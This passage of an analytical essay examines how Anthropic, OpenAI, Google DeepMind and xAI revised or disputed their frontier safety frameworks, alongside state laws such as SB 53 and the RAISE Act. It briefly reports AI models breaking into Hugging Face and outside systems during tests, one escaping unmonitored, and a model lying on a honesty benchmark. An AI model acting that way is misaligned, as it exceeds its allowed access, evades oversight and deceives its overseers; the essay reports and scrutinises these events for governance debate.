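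Outsiders can debate those reasons, which don't depend on any test result. But Anthropic made the argument just before it had to meet the standard, though it could have made it at any time in the previous seven months. It did not say in the changelog whether its security would have met the old standard. A reader can accept the argument and still suspect that the deadline prompted Anthropic to make it.

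Some revisions make a framework stricter in one way and looser in another. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has required only potential damage comparable to COVID-19, so it covers less destructive weapons. But it now covers only models that can replace a scarce specialist, whereas the earlier version covered models that significantly helped a team of experts. Six weeks after that change, Anthropic made its threshold for automated AI research harder to reach.

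### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of public safety goals, Risk Reports, and promises that depend on what competitors do.

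The old commitment always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made a much broader exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

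Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem, but its announcement of version 3.0 also gave reasons from its experience with the policy. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons capability, and slower studies did not establish whether the models were dangerous. By the time a laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but it had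 a weak case for asking others to do the same because it was uncertain about the danger itself.

Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not have been able to achieve the strictest security alone. Anthropic cited RAND's assessment that SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale, was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

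Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave one reason for the change. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But when a rule imposes very burdensome requirements on a company that finds a dangerous capability, the company has a reason not to find one, which can make its tests less trustworthy.

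Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. Under version 2.2, reaching even the lower research threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The milder consequences may have made crossing the threshold easier to admit. But some pressure not to admit it remained, since METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, months before the announcement.

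GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the change and became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for Anthropic:

1. It could keep the commitment and really pause, which in its view would leave it behind and unable to do important safety research.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
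3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and offer more disclosure.

They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep. They had already considered a real pause unlikely.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. The reaction would probably be milder if Anthropic acknowledged in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptable and then explained why it was releasing the model anyway. A pause could also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which might have helped with the collective action problem.

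Anthropic had more than three options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain level. It could have done either without agreeing to stop while competitors continued.

Anthropic's account also contains evidence for firm requirements. Anthropic credits the old policy with leading it to develop better classifiers, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. The goals in its new roadmap are not requirements, so missing one would embarrass the company but not delay a model. Anthropic met its jailbreak testing goal early, which is encouraging, but goals that conflict with a release will be a better test of the roadmap.

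Critics had predicted the retreat. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose safety promises cut into its returns. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining in November 2026 counts against the strongest form of this view. But its executives chose that delay and can end it, whereas under the old policy, outsiders could have said that a pause was due.

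Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. They noticed that version 3.0 no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no explanation. Five months later, it reported that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so the removal of cyber operations in particular needed an explanation.

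### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels in April 2025 because they had not affected its decisions, but it also removed a limit that depended on them. Under the 2023 framework, it would not release a model whose risk was above Medium after safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, it could release a model at the High level with adequate safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing one at the Critical level if a rival had already released something similar.

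OpenAI's old and new rules are more similar than they sound. The old rule allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if safeguards brought its risk down to Medium. The new rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't set a level that the remaining risk must reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the framework is not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

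That weakness became important three months later, when OpenAI began to rely on safeguards for ChatGPT agent and needed the kind of fixed limit on residual risk that it had dropped. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI changed the rule to release that model.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria for tracked dangers. The company wrote those criteria in the same revision, so they don't independently support the decision. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures can reduce harm, but they don't set a capability level at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

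On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework, which could turn out to be a correction or a retreat. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the evidence about Astra and the July break-in. That explanation is plausible because the old framework did little to address dangerous behaviour during tests. But a company that has just found a model near its highest threshold also has a strong motive to move the threshold.

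So far, OpenAI has avoided the most obvious abuse, which would be to redefine a level to avoid applying it. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing wording instead of waiting for a new definition, and it was still using the same levels for GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was working on a framework to formalize this practice. Such a requirement would be stricter than the 2025 framework, which has few conditions on training below the Critical level.

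When the new version appears, the easiest way to check it will be to apply it to Astra. If Astra no longer counts as Critical, OpenAI should explain which part of the old definition was wrong.

It is also unclear who inside OpenAI will apply the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

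### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind's Tracked levels are the clearest example of a stricter rule. They extended the company's process to lesser risks, which added work and brought no obvious commercial advantage.

An earlier change at Google DeepMind deserves more suspicion. The company revised its Critical levels in September 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, and by November it had cleared the model under the new wording. The company's reason was that the new standard better matched real-world harm, which may well be true. It could have removed most of the doubt by also publishing its finding under the old standard.

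### What the law adds

The laws passed so far mostly require a company to have a framework and follow it, but let the company write the thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, also forbids misleading statements about compliance. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). This is far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in OpenAI's own framework. Although the law defines how severe a harm must be, the company still decides which abilities would make such a harm likely.

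New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar rules. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

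In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including after release, and the Code of Practice details how its signatories can do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these duties. If OpenAI has reason to think its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it reassesses the model and updates its report. Every six months, it considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. If its annual assessment finds that it has not followed the code, it will write a plan to fix this.

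The penalties in the American laws are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote in spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year, so it took in the equivalent of the maximum fine about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if it markets itself as careful.

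The federal government has mainly used voluntary arrangements. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, an executive order signed on 2 June directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release.

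Thresholds set by the government avoid the main weakness of the frameworks, which is that a company can rewrite its own thresholds. But developers can refuse access, and the public can't examine a classified benchmark. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, companies also commit to independent evaluation, though they still negotiate the terms with their evaluators.

### Why companies keep separate legal documents

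OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a voluntary framework and a separate one for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important, and it uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense instead of adopting California's definition.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI wants to be able to go beyond the law in places and use different definitions in the Preparedness Framework. For example, some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework has no such minimum.

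This defence is reasonable, because if every ambitious promise became legally binding, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The two documents also serve different readers, since a regulator wants to know whether the company meets the law's definitions.

The drawback is that the company can put its strictest promises in the document with the least legal force. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. She calls Anthropic's compliance document significantly thinner than its voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it did not change the document that the law requires Anthropic to follow.

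A single framework would not have preserved the commitment, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic change that document too. But each promise would have been enforceable while it remained in the framework, so Anthropic would have had to revise a promise before departing from it.

OpenAI's two documents overlap more. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two of the three tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, use almost the same wording as High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. The lowest tier resembles the levels that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation, which is similar to a risk category that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework. This category has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory.

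The governance document omits the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level. It says instead that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It lists abilities for each tier but no separate set of actions.

OpenAI has more detailed rules for changing the document. Its legal department oversees updates and presents important ones to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in Europe. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's rule for its voluntary policy requires faster publication. With a 30-day limit, a company that releases models every few weeks could release one under new rules before the public can read them.

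### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first major dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses such a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, and had therefore broken California's law as well as its own framework.

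OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first on benchmarks of independent work. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber abilities, it would have assumed that the model might have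 both.

Several readers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler, also rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Calvin thought OpenAI was calling its rules unclear because it had neither followed them nor changed them before the release.

The strongest point against OpenAI is that it published its narrower reading of the framework at the same time as the model that benefited from it. Even if OpenAI had always intended that reading, publishing it then had the same effect as changing the rule on the day it applied. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework a month earlier.

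OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general, who has the legal authority to examine the claim, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Under the law, a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

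A similar complaint might be harder to make now because OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, and that document does not contain the disputed rule. A critic could still argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts under the law, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated them because of the complaint.

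The dispute returned in July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which made it hard for OpenAI to keep arguing that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. According to Constantin's account of the August announcement, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The rule may not cover research tests, but it was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

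Critics also argued that the models had already reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …*, reports that Johnston thought a plain reading of the level's definition supported this argument. The models had tried different routes into Hugging Face over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

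Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI might require, for instance, an attack that gave the model deep control over a computer's operating system. One break-in is also weak evidence that a model can attack many hardened systems, though the definition's other condition, a new strategy against a hardened target, requires only one break-in.

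OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition. It said it was investigating with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In September it described Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not given either July model that rating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

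### Disputes at other companies

The Midas Project has questioned Google's compliance as well as OpenAI's. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new assessment when an update materially increases performance. A Google spokesperson first said that the existing assessment applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had done additional safety tests.

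A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety information. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that customers had used it for that week while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The evidence is circumstantial, and Google may have done the necessary tests without publishing them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to test if it doesn't have to publish the results at release.

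The case of xAI is simpler because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent.

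xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit. A score so close to a fixed limit could be a coincidence, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed. The number did not make xAI obey its rule, but it let outsiders see the problem within a week. Nobody needed to argue about the meaning of "hardened" or "meaningful".

### Checking compliance and setting better rules

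Few outsiders have systematically checked whether companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 experts found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The experts also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited.

Under its policy, Anthropic pays a third party about once a year to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can check, for example, whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but does not judge whether the report's conclusions were right. Anthropic also gives its board a quarterly summary of employees' reports of possible violations, and promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

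Audits like those in Illinois could make such checks more independent, but an auditor can only be as demanding as the rules allow. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because it wrote the framework to be easy to follow. A company that loosened a threshold before an audit would probably pass too. Audits would be more useful if they also covered changes to the framework since the previous audit and the company's evidence for each change.

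Gallagher prefers the model of financial accounting. In the United States, an independent nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to public companies, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies that compete to develop the technical methods.

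The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for leaving more to the companies, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good standards. The revision histories give this some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI both found their own rules out of date within two or three years. A slow public body could have left worse rules in place for longer. But this is mainly an argument against putting technical details in legislation, since a specialist body could update its rules every few months.

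OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have also begun to call for shared capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want all developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. A shared threshold would be harder for one company to change when its own model got close. But if the companies adjusted the thresholds by agreement among themselves, they could still loosen one that had become inconvenient for all of them.
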